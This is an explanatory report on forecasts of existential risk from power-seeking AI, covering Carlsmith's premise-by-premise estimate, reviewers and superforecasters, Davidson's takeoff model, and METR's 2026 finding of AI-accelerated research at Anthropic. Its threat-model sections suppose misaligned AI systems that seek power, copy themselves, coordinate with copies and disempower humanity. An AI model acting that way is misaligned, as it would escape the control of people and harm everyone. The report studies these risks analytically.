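The six-step layout lets readers replace any number with their own, and entrants in later prize contests borrowed it. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points, to 75%, 90%, 50%, 75% and 50%, brings the product to 12%, while lowering each by ten points brings it to just under 2%. Someone who is certain that APS systems will be affordable by 2070 but otherwise agrees with Carlsmith gets 8%.

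Carlsmith ran a similar test with low and high values for each premise and got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He put both ranges in a footnote and the 5% in the abstract. He thought he should probably add a percentage point or two for disasters of the same kind that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised the total to over 10%.

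He had two more general doubts. The picture felt to him like one very specific way things could go, and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. And most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. He had tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers, but only "hazily".

### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to work through the report's premises. Carlsmith published twelve of their reviews, with some replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. An academic economist wrote another but declined to make it public. Open Philanthropy approached some reviewers because it expected them to disagree with the report in one direction or the other, and others to learn how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. It also invited staff of the Global Priorities Institute, a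 research centre at Oxford. When a reader noted the lack of mainstream machine learning researchers, Carlsmith replied that their reactions hadn't been the priority.

In its form *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for only "a loose sense" of how likely each claim was, and offered them emails or a call with Carlsmith while they read.

The most pessimistic were Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. Neel Nanda, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel were researchers interested in AI risk. A software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist stayed anonymous.

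| Reviewer | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 | A main point |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | over 77% | Society would respond incompetently even if alignment were only moderately hard |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | APS systems may well arrive by 2030, and clear warnings may never come |
| Lifland | 30% | The report gives too little weight to the number of developers |
| Levinstein | 12% | People might hand power to AI voluntarily |
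| Nanda | 9% | Those who deploy AI will be biased, as well as weighing costs and benefits |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | Society has a better chance of avoiding high-impact failures |
| Wallace | 2% | APS systems are probably much further off |
| Anonymous engineer | 2% | Early warnings would prevent high-impact failures |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Correcting misaligned systems should be relatively easy |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | It may be easy to train systems not to seek power |
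| Anonymous computer scientist | under 0.001% | Human misuse of AI might trigger the corrections first |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | Disempowerment is unlikely to be permanent |

Seven of the twelve reviewers gave estimates below Carlsmith's 5%. The median is about 3%, but high estimates from Soares and Kokotajlo raise the average to about 17%. Neither figure can represent expert opinion, since Open Philanthropy chose some of the reviewers for their disagreement.

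The reviewers' answers to individual premises are more informative than their totals. Of the eleven reviewers who gave a separate figure for incentives, ten put it between 50% and 90%. Estimates ranged from 10% to over 99% for timelines and from under 1% to 95% for disempowerment. Two people with the same total could also be worried about very different things. Wallace gave higher odds than Carlsmith to both high-impact failures and disempowerment, and his total is only 2% mainly because he gave a 10% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. If they were certain to be feasible by then, his other figures would give 17%.

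### The superforecasters

A larger exercise began in 2022, prompted by the FTX Future Fund, the cryptocurrency exchange's philanthropic fund. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding through a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company whose "superforecasters" have a strong record of accurate predictions.

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered Carlsmith's questions separately. Good Judgment labelled ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts, and all but four let it publish their written reviews. It then moved the questions to a shared platform where the forecasters could challenge one another. Other superforecasters also added their views there. After a final round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest answers. Carlsmith reported these medians alongside his own estimates in *Superforecasting the premises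 in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters separately, 2022 | Superforecasters' final answer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
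| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about whether people would build dangerous systems. Their figures for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. They were much less pessimistic about what would happen after deployment, where their three figures multiply to 0.5% and his to about 25%.

The largest proportional gap is in the estimates for disempowerment. Multiplying Carlsmith's figures for disempowerment and catastrophe by their other four gives 4%. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about whether society could contain AI systems that had already done a great deal of damage, and about how bad it would be to fail.

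The forecasters disagreed about whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which their median does not show. In the first round, nine gave this claim 95% or more and eight gave it 20% or less. They may have read the question differently, or they may have disagreed about how much human control matters. Carlsmith regarded this premise as largely a matter of ethics and saw little reason to defer to forecasters on it. The forecasters also gave AGI only a 40% chance by 2070, half of what they gave APS systems. Carlsmith had set a lower bar for APS systems, so the two figures are compatible, but he wondered whether the definitions differed enough to explain the gap.

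The superforecasters' answer to another question makes them look less complacent. Assuming that AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that humans would lose control of it by 2200, resulting in extinction or a drastic loss of future potential.

Carlsmith moved somewhat towards the superforecasters' lower estimates, but not far. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, their record on long-range questions was less proven, and he had already taken into account that some thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did. But he accepted that if higher estimates from them would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him less worried.

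Carlsmith also compared himself to the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who still disagreed with superforecasters after the two groups discussed the question. The superforecasters' median chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was about 2%, and the domain experts' was 12%. A tournament participant objected in a comment on his post that most of the superforecasters hadn't engaged with the arguments in any depth. This objection applies less to Good Judgment's forecasters, most of whom wrote public reviews.

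### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for the mistake of dividing an event into many steps, giving each a modest-sounding probability, and concluding from the small product that the event is unlikely. People rarely feel entitled to give a step a probability as high as 97%, but six steps at 90% each multiply to only 53%. Reaching Soares's 77% with six equally likely steps would require about 96% on each.

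Carlsmith discussed the problem in the report itself. One difficulty is that readers have to estimate the chance of disempowerment as if the earlier premises were true. They have to picture a world in which companies have already released badly aligned systems that have done a trillion dollars of damage. The authorities have probably ignored warnings too, and that world should look less competent than today's. Anyone who answers with today's world in mind will give too low an estimate. Another difficulty is that the disaster could happen even if a premise were false, for instance if someone released a system that didn't look attractive to deploy.

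Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praised the report as clear and well reasoned and agreed that the chance was at least 5%, but thought 5% was much too low. He reduced the argument to three steps, assigning 85% to timelines, 95% to a version of alignment difficulty and 95% to catastrophe following. He argued that, if anything, survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, so multiplying the steps should lower the chance of survival rather than catastrophe.

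Some of the other answers suggest that the effect is real. Garfinkel was surprised that his figures multiplied to only 0.4%, and would have guessed closer to a couple of per cent. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall answer was 65%. Among the superforecasters, one AI expert gave probabilities for the premises that multiply to 0.4% but an overall answer of 15%, though another forecaster's multiply to 16%, and that forecaster's overall answer was 12%. Large gaps like the expert's could also mean that people were counting disasters the premises leave out, or had misunderstood the exercise.

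The superforecasters' final median estimates for the separate premises multiply to 0.2%, while their overall estimate was 1%. Some or all of this gap could come from the calculation, because multiplying each person's estimates and then taking the median can give a different result from multiplying the medians.

Carlsmith defended splitting the argument into premises in a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, his announcement of the report. He replied to a critic that a single estimate can hide the fact that several things must all happen, and that giving up on splitting claims wouldn't solve anything. As a check, he had rewritten the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

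A careless choice of how many steps to use can bias the result. A commenter on the reviews pointed out that anyone can add trivial conditions, such as the universe not having collapsed in the meantime. Ten such conditions, each given a cautious 99% probability, would lower the answer by about a tenth. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) divides nearly the same argument differently, with a separate precondition that some systems know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

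Even so, the effect can't account for most of the disagreement. Garfinkel's intuitive estimate was perhaps five times his calculated one, but still below Carlsmith's 5%. Soares's estimate was more than thirty times Garfinkel's intuitive one, because they disagree about how hard alignment will be and how well people will cope.

### Avoiding disaster or reaching safety

Lifland objected to how Carlsmith framed the question. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to picture one AI system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would disempower everyone. Lifland thought this made it hard to properly account for how many developers there would be. He wanted forecasters to ask how likely humanity is to reach a "win condition", a term from strategy board games for a position from which a player is confident of winning. For humanity, this would be a position in which no developer is likely ever to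 release an AI system that takes over.

If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that took over, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%, but someone who considered only a typical developer would estimate 5%. Real developers wouldn't be independent, since they would copy one another's safety methods and react to one another's accidents, so the true figure could be much lower than 64%.

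Carlsmith replied that the probability of a near-ideal future was too broad a target, because it would include human misuse of AI, disappointing but not disastrous outcomes, and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that what matters is reaching a state in which nobody deploys such a system, and that the report could have emphasized this more. Lifland accepted that other risks were out of scope, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

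The two framings should give the same answer, because the chance of avoiding a disaster is one minus the chance of suffering it. Lifland didn't dispute this, but he thought the framing biased people's estimates. His own estimates, including 80% for disempowerment, combined to a probability about six times Carlsmith's. He put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI, including ones outside the six premises, at about 35–40%.

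### Reviewers who thought the premises too likely

Several of the sceptics doubted the ideas of planning and objectives on which the argument rests. Garfinkel used AlphaGo as an example. One version of the program searches ahead through possible moves and plays better with more time to search. Another version outputs the move its training favours without searching, and extra time doesn't help it. Garfinkel would call only the first a planner in a strict sense. Kokotajlo thought a large enough network might learn to do something like the search internally.

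The dispute matters because Carlsmith defined planning loosely. He counted a system as planning if something like a simulation of outcomes helps determine what it does. This definition covers more future systems than a strict one would, but makes it less clear that all of them would notice and exploit opportunities to gain power.

Wallace suspected that nobody will learn to build APS systems without also learning a great deal about how to give AI systems goals. If so, the abilities that make these systems dangerous would come with the means of controlling them. He therefore put the probability that alignment would be difficult at 30% instead of 40%.

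Aschenbrenner's case rested on competition. He compared misaligned AI to China, which he described as a badly misaligned agent that has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, controls the world's second-largest military and probably seeks power. He worried about China, but thought that rivals are generally very good at keeping such agents in check, and expected the same of AI. Carlsmith also expected correction to work in many cases, and noted that countries had given up human cloning and cut back nuclear power. But he listed advantages of AI that no government has, including a system's ability to copy itself widely and coordinate closely with its copies. Aschenbrenner's comparison is strongest if AI capabilities grow slowly enough for rivals to respond, and he said that his optimism assumed no sudden leap.

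Thorstad's total, about one in five million, depends mostly on two of his estimates, 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. Replacing both with Carlsmith's 40% would raise the total to 0.7%. Thorstad found Carlsmith's positive case for instrumental convergence too thin, and his later *What power seeking theorems do not show* criticises the mathematical results that other writers cite in support of the idea. Carlsmith mentioned one such theorem in a footnote, as a formal version of a similar argument, but his own case relies on the informal point that power is useful for most goals, so refuting the theorems would leave it largely unchanged.

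On alignment difficulty, Thorstad's answer was one in a thousand, while the other reviewers who gave a number ranged from 15% to 95%. An extreme probability isn't a mistake in itself, as a commenter on the reviews said to someone who had laughed at Thorstad's total, but this one leaves almost no room for the possibility that any of the other reviewers had seen something he had missed.

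## The compute-centric model of AI takeoff

Some of the optimism among Carlsmith's reviewers depended on AI not improving too quickly. Aschenbrenner thought rivals would keep misaligned AI in check, provided its abilities didn't leap ahead of theirs. Davidson's takeoff report estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of the mental work that people do for pay to being able to do all of it.

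### Letting AI into the research

Davidson kept the core of Cotra's method, in which developers build AGI once they can afford the computation it takes. He also kept her probability distribution for the amount required, with two adjustments. He raised the requirement tenfold, because AI that can do every cognitive task is harder to build than transformative AI, and he lowered from 10% to 4% the chance that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough. His central estimate is 10^36 FLOP.

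Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* sets out his main departures from Cotra for readers who might not accept the whole framework. In Cotra's model, algorithms and chips improve at rates she fixed in advance, while in Davidson's they improve in response to research spending, which grows as AGI comes nearer. In his model, AI also does part of the research long before it can do everything.

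Better algorithms make the largest training run more effective, so the resulting model can do more kinds of research task. They also reduce the compute needed to run each model, so more copies can work on the tasks AI already does. Both effects speed up the search for still better algorithms. Better chips have the same effects, but more slowly, because manufacturing them takes time.

### The gap between a fifth and all

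Davidson counted a task as cognitive if someone could in principle do it remotely or if the brain does it. Working out why a pipe leaks counts, but the purely physical part of fixing it doesn't. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. By his definition, AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable, organisations could adapt within a year, and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. The AI doesn't have to have been deployed.

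Davidson admitted that it was fairly arbitrary to start measuring takeoff when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks. A single success, such as driverless vehicles, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. That 20% of the world's cognitive work was worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

The "effective FLOP gap" is the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AGI and the amount needed to train AI that can do that first fifth. Davidson's best guess was 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and he thought anything from one to eight orders plausible. His evidence was a set of weak clues that disagreed:

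- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which makes about five orders of magnitude.
- Among humans, a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. Extending that line "heroically", as he put it, a brain ten times larger would add 120 points, and matching it would take only one or two orders.
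- If short-horizon training is enough for the first fifth of tasks but the hardest ones need Cotra's long horizons, the gap is more than five orders.

The difficulty of automating only part of a job suggested a smaller gap. If companies need years to rearrange work around a partial tool, the first AI that is easy to adopt may be nearly able to do the whole job.

An outside reviewer, whose answers appear in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, thought some of Davidson's evidence about the gap between the easiest and hardest paid tasks for AI was of the wrong kind. Comparing strong Go players with weak ones shows only how ability varies within one domain, and AI passed the best humans at Go before it had begun to do much other work. The reviewer gave the brain-size comparison some weight, because IQ matters in so many domains, but only as a loose minimum for the gap. Other clues also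 set minimums, so the reviewer thought Davidson should have used the largest of them rather than something like their average. That objection is convincing, and it implies a wider gap and a slower takeoff.

Davidson also needed a figure for the distance between today's AI and the 20% mark. The model sets the gap between 1% and 20% at another two orders of magnitude, half the size of the main gap. In the full text, the *Takeoff speeds report*, he wrote that his real guess was that this lower gap was about as large as the main one, or larger.

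He used the smaller figure to avoid a contradiction. If AGI needs 10^30 FLOP and both gaps are four orders of magnitude wide, AI able to do 1% of tasks would need only 10^22 FLOP. Developers had already trained a model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so AI should have been doing far more than 1% of paid work, but its revenues were too small for that.

### One run of the model

With Davidson's best-guess inputs, AI can do about 1% of tasks at 10^30 FLOP of effective compute, 20% at 10^32, half at around 5 × 10^33 and all of them at 10^36. At each time step, the model calculates the size of the largest training run, the share of tasks AI can therefore do, and how much that speeds up everything else.

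In the model, investment follows its existing trend until AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. Davidson called this point "wake up" because he expected companies and governments to grasp the economic and strategic stakes around then. From then on, the share of the world's computing power that goes into the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a ceiling. Global spending on AI computation doubles about every three years. Human effort grows by about 25% a year in software research and 17% in chip research.

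Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative software research doubles the efficiency of algorithms about 1.25 times. Each new doubling of efficiency therefore takes about 1.7 times as much research as the last, so a constant number of researchers would make slower progress over time. Chip research has higher returns, with about five doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research, but the model reduces the returns in both fields as they approach physical limits.

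With human effort alone, a simple version of the calculation gives about eight years to cross the gap of four orders of magnitude. The full model, which includes more bottlenecks, gives about twelve.

Automation shortens this. In its simplest form, the model treats research input as

research input = (human labour)^(1 − f) × (effective compute used to run AI)^f

where f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI does. The growth rate of research input is a weighted average of the growth rates of labour and compute. Human effort in software grows by 25% a year and effective compute by roughly 100%, so the growth that AI contributes overtakes the growth from new researchers when f is about a quarter. With bottlenecks, Davidson thought about 35% more realistic.

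The bottlenecks come from tasks that AI can't yet do. Suppose AI does half of the tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Unlimited AI on the automated half could raise output by at most another factor of four, because the human half would then limit it. Automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x), and by at most 1/(1 − x)^3 on Davidson's best guess about the strength of the bottlenecks. The range is 1.25 to about 2 for a fifth of the tasks and 4 to 64 for three quarters. Davidson called his evidence for the strength of the bottlenecks only weakly relevant.

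With automation included, the same run crosses the gap in about five years. Davidson explained the size of this effect with a small calculation. He assumed that research speed is inversely proportional to the share of the gap still to cross. The last 80% then takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units of time, instead of the 0.8 units it would take without any speed-up, a 2.5-fold reduction.

Most of the acceleration comes at the end. In the median of Davidson's simulations, the efficiency of AI software doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and about every ten weeks when it is one year away. World economic growth accelerates too, but Davidson warned that the growth rates were too high because the model leaves out the delay between developing AI and using it.

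Davidson expected superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at practically every cognitive task, within a year of AI reaching the 100% mark unless people deliberately slowed down. He gave about a 65% chance that AI systems would for a time improve their own software faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips, and he returned to this question in later work.

### Three years, and several dates

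The forecast of about three years comes from 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The best-guess run takes five years. For the simulations, Davidson discarded draws in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This reduced the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and shortened takeoff to about four years. The simulations also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work, which shortens takeoff by about another year. Among simulations that reach full automation by 2100, a tenth cross the gap in under ten months and a tenth need more than twelve years.

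Sources that quote the model disagree about when full automation arrives, because they are quoting different calculations.

| Calculation | All cognitive tasks automatable | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Best-guess inputs, one run | 2044 | 5 |
| Best-guess inputs in the interactive version | 2040 | about 3.5 |
| Median of the 10,000 simulations | 2043 | 3 |
| Same simulations, but AGI needs a median of 10^31 FLOP | late 2033 | 1.7 |

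The 2040 date is earlier than the 2044 date mainly because it includes an option that lets developers make up for a smaller training run by giving the trained model more computation when it runs. OpenAI had found that having a model write 100 solutions to a maths problem and then picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimated that the option brings the best-guess date forward by about five years. Open Philanthropy's published summary uses 2043 as the headline date. These figures are from the 2023 version, before anyone reran the takeoff model with newer data.

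The last row matters most for anyone reusing the number. Davidson ranks the amount of computation AGI needs as the input with the most influence on takeoff speed, and he took his estimate of it from Cotra. Lowering the median of that estimate by five orders of magnitude moves the date by about a decade and nearly halves the length of takeoff.

Davidson's personal median was three years, the same as in the simulations, but he put more weight on both extremes. He gave about a 10% chance to a takeoff of under three months, partly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model can't represent. He gave a 20% chance to one of more than ten years, since gathering data, deploying systems and moving workers to new jobs all take time.

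### From a spreadsheet to a website

Davidson had a working spreadsheet version of the model by December 2021. He spent the following year adding features, answering comments and checking how far the results depended on his assumptions. The report was essentially complete before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it came out about two months later. His assumption that investors would suddenly "wake up" to AI therefore predated the surge of interest that followed ChatGPT.

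Epoch rewrote the spreadsheet as a program and built a website where anyone can adjust the inputs and see how the dates change. Davidson credited Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas and thanked a long list of commenters, including Cotra, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Soares. Some of these commenters disagreed strongly with one another about takeoff, so the draft had critical readers before publication.

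Davidson's report was still a draft when he presented it in March 2023 at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, according to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. In the full text, he left himself reminders to add links and confirm figures, and wondered in a note whether Jaime Sevilla of Epoch could check one of the estimates.

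The anonymous reviewer called the work "something close to the best that can be done" with this kind of analysis, and compared it to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750. The reviewer also wanted a test against reality, such as starting the model in 2012 and comparing its output with the next ten years of AI progress. Without such a test, readers can judge each assumption but have little evidence about how well the assumptions work together.

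The reviewer also questioned the model's assumption that a better algorithm multiplies the value of computation by the same factor at every scale. Studies of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, suggested that its advantage over an older design grows with the size of the training run. The reviewer calculated that the gain from an improvement measured at 10^24 FLOP would be about 150 times larger at 10^36 FLOP. Three such improvements would make the model's estimate of algorithmic progress too low by a factor of several million. This extrapolates a long way from one comparison, but if correct, it would bring AGI much closer.

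### When harder tasks make easier tasks easier

One critic went through the model's code in 2023 and found an odd result. Raising the training requirement for the hardest cognitive tasks 1,000-fold, while leaving it unchanged for the first 20% of tasks, makes "wake up" happen about two and a half years earlier.

This happens because the code derives the requirement for every level of automation from two inputs, the requirement for AGI and the size of the main gap. The gap below 20% is always half the size of the gap above it, so when the last tasks become harder and the upper gap widens, the lower gap widens too. The 20% mark stays where it is, so the thresholds for 5% or 10% fall and investors wake up sooner.

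The critic rewrote the thresholds so that the early ones did not move. The change in belief then had no effect on the early milestones, and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of about 8.6. Davidson replied that if tasks cluster closely above the 20% mark, one should expect them to cluster below it as well. That is a reasonable default for someone with no other information, but it doesn't help a person who has learned something about only the hardest tasks, which is the case the critic described. When the critic also widened the lower gap to match Davidson's own guess, the date of AGI moved more than two years earlier. A choice Davidson had made for convenience affected the date about as much as some of the inputs he had argued for at length.

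The critic objected more broadly to lessons that Davidson offered even to people who rejected his framework. One was that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier, because useful AI starts helping with research sooner. Davidson estimated that making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years. This result comes from changing one input and holding the others fixed, but in reality one fact can change several inputs at once.

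For example, bottlenecks that slow takeoff may also make it harder for AI to replace human researchers. The critic found a set of inputs of this kind for which a slower takeoff goes with a later AGI. Davidson's lesson is therefore true of the model, but whether it is true of AI depends on why takeoff is slow.

In a reply to critics, Davidson also called it "a significant weakness of the report" that he hadn't modelled firms' incentives to invest. In the model, investment rises because the 6% threshold has passed, whatever companies expect to earn. He was less worried about how long displaced workers take to find new work, because he expected this to matter more in the wider economy than in AI research, where most of the acceleration happens.

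### Five reasons for a longer timeline

Trent Kannegieter accepted the feedback loop but argued in a 2023 review that real obstacles would push the dates back. He presented the review to Davidson, who encouraged him to make it public. Its five arguments don't depend on one another:

- **Data.** Training data may get worse as AI-generated text fills the internet, and copyright lawsuits may put some of it out of reach. The model has no input for data at all.
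- **Abstract reasoning.** Adding computation to the models of 2020 won't give them common sense, so progress may stall until someone has a new idea.
- **Economic growth.** Automation will raise GDP by less than the model assumes, which leaves less money for the next round of research.
- **Duplicated effort.** Ten times as many researchers don't work ten times as fast, and AI companies that keep secrets from one another waste more effort than the model allows for.
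- **Taiwan.** A Chinese invasion would cut off the main source of advanced chips and set progress back by about 20 months.

Davidson replied that synthetic data might fill the gap, that investment could rise as a share of GDP even if GDP didn't grow much, and that new talent would enter the field. The most active debate was about duplicated research effort. Lowering the model's setting for it from 0.7 to 0.1, which means more duplication, delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045. Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, got a delay of only two or three years with shorter-timeline inputs. He also doubted that this was the right setting to change, because if AI writes the code and each researcher works twice as fast, the number of researchers hasn't grown and there is no extra duplication.

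Of the five arguments, the one about reasoning looks weakest as of 2026, because AI agents now complete research tasks that would take a person hours. But it wasn't entirely wrong, since much of the improvement came from training models to reason at length before answering, which took new ideas as well as more computation. The anonymous reviewer had said that a trick roughly like this might carry AI "over the finish line" within a few years, and that the takeoff model couldn't represent it well. The argument about Taiwan describes a risk that the takeoff model leaves out by design, but that any real-world forecast should include.

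### Evidence from inside the companies

When Davidson published, there was almost no data on his model's central mechanism. By late 2026 there was some, mostly from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May. It objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated, which is the core of Davidson's model.

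Staff from the same group then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main measurement, an index of combined benchmark scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other developers' models.

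METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This matters for the comparison because in Davidson's model, a takeoff can also speed up when companies spend more on training.

If AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. In his post, Davidson expected AI to have sped up AI research by about 1.3 times on a cautious estimate, or 1.8 times on a more aggressive one, by the time it could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks. The aggressive estimate assumed that AI had automated 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research. If these figures are taken at face value, Anthropic in October 2026 was about where Davidson had placed the start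 of takeoff.

The match is suggestive, but METR measured how fast finished models improved, while Davidson's figure is for the speed of the research behind them. Models also improve because companies train them with more computation, so doubling the overall pace of improvement may take more than a doubling of research speed. METR's result covers tasks with clear answers, at one company. It doesn't show what share of research AI has taken over. It also doesn't measure the share of the economy's tasks that AI could do, which Davidson used to define the start and end of takeoff.

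His simulations offer another, even less secure comparison. In them, the pace of software progress doubles between five and two years before full automation. This doesn't establish that Anthropic is two to five years from that point, because the simulations started from slow software progress, with a doubling about every two and a half years. A company that started from a faster rate could double its pace at a quite different distance from full automation.

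Outsiders can't check METR's estimate closely because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic had given a lower figure publicly, saying in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the version Anthropic kept private was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators there. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

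Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that huge gains in coding can produce modest gains in research, though some of his colleagues reject the argument. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half can't go any faster, even free and instant code can only double the output. This is the lower end of Davidson's range, 1/(1 − x). Kwa was in effect arguing for stronger bottlenecks than Davidson's best guess, and their strength is one of the inputs Davidson had the least evidence for.

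In September, OpenAI also described how AI is speeding up its own research, and its chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

A direct test of Davidson's model would need a value for f, the share of research tasks that AI does, weighted by each task's importance to progress. It would also need to measure how much more training it takes for AI to master the parts of research it learns late than the parts it learns early, because the model derives its dates from that difference.

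## How the estimates were revised from 2022 to 2026

Carlsmith was the first to revise his estimate. In May 2022 he added a note to the power-seeking report saying that his estimate had risen since April 2021 and was above 10%. The abstract gives the original 5%, followed by the higher figure in brackets.

The note gives no reason for the change and no new probabilities for the six premises. When he compared his premises with the superforecasters' in 2023, he used the 2021 figures. A belief that powerful AI was coming sooner could not have taken him past 10% by itself, because even if he had become certain of both the timelines and incentives premises, the estimate would have risen only to 9.9% with the other four unchanged. Unless he had stopped multiplying the premises, he must also have become more worried about alignment or society's response, or have counted disasters that the premises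 leave out. Earlier arrival could explain some of that worry, because it leaves less time to prepare.

### Cotra's median moves to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% two years earlier) and 60% by 2050. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the change on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, and a reader asked him to add the 15% chance by 2030 to the title in case people thought they were safe until 2040.

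Her most important reason was that she had lowered her bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for AI to automate most machine learning research and engineering, since a much faster AI field would soon build systems that could automate the rest of science. For example, if researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist and automation made them ten times as fast, they would need one year.

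This also weakened the case for long horizons. Cotra had based that case on the need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, and by 2022 she had seen little sign that this ability was taking less compute to train. But she no longer thought the first transformative systems needed it, because coding models trained on short tasks might speed up AI research enough. Part of the ten-year shift therefore comes from redefining the event, and the 2050 and 2040 medians date slightly different things.

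She gave several other reasons for shorter timelines:

- A language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain might be enough. Its horizon would be about one second, while her short-horizon anchor had assumed about 32.
- Commercial success would draw more money into chips and algorithms, and early AI systems would do some of the research. Davidson was already working on this.
- Deep learning had kept improving with scale. She counted this as a modest update, because her model had already given an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would eventually be enough.
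- AI had beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks.
- She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Three corrections, of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 times, multiply to nearly ten.

The price correction is the easiest to convert into years. In the medium-horizon calculation, it moves the crossing from about 2044 to about 2040.

Most of the reasons on Cotra's list are arguments, and she said her updates came largely from thinking and talking with people rather than from events in the world. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten later quoted this remark to support the suspicion that the revisions had followed opinion. Cotra herself named pressures in both directions. A big change would make her earlier view look less reasonable, but most of her friends already believed in short timelines.

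Two things pushed her the other way, though less strongly. One was her surprise that companies hadn't done more to commercialise language models (OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later). The other was the 2022 Chinchilla result, which showed that developers had been training models that were too large on too little data. It implied that the number of training examples should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, faster than Cotra had assumed.

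Readers were puzzled that the discovery would delay anything, since the old recipe still worked and the new one gave better results for the same computation. Cotra's method takes the size of the model from the brain and then estimates how much data a model of that size needs. The new recipe uses more data for a model of a given size, so it raised the estimate of the computation required. The readers had the stronger argument, because developers don't have to build a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

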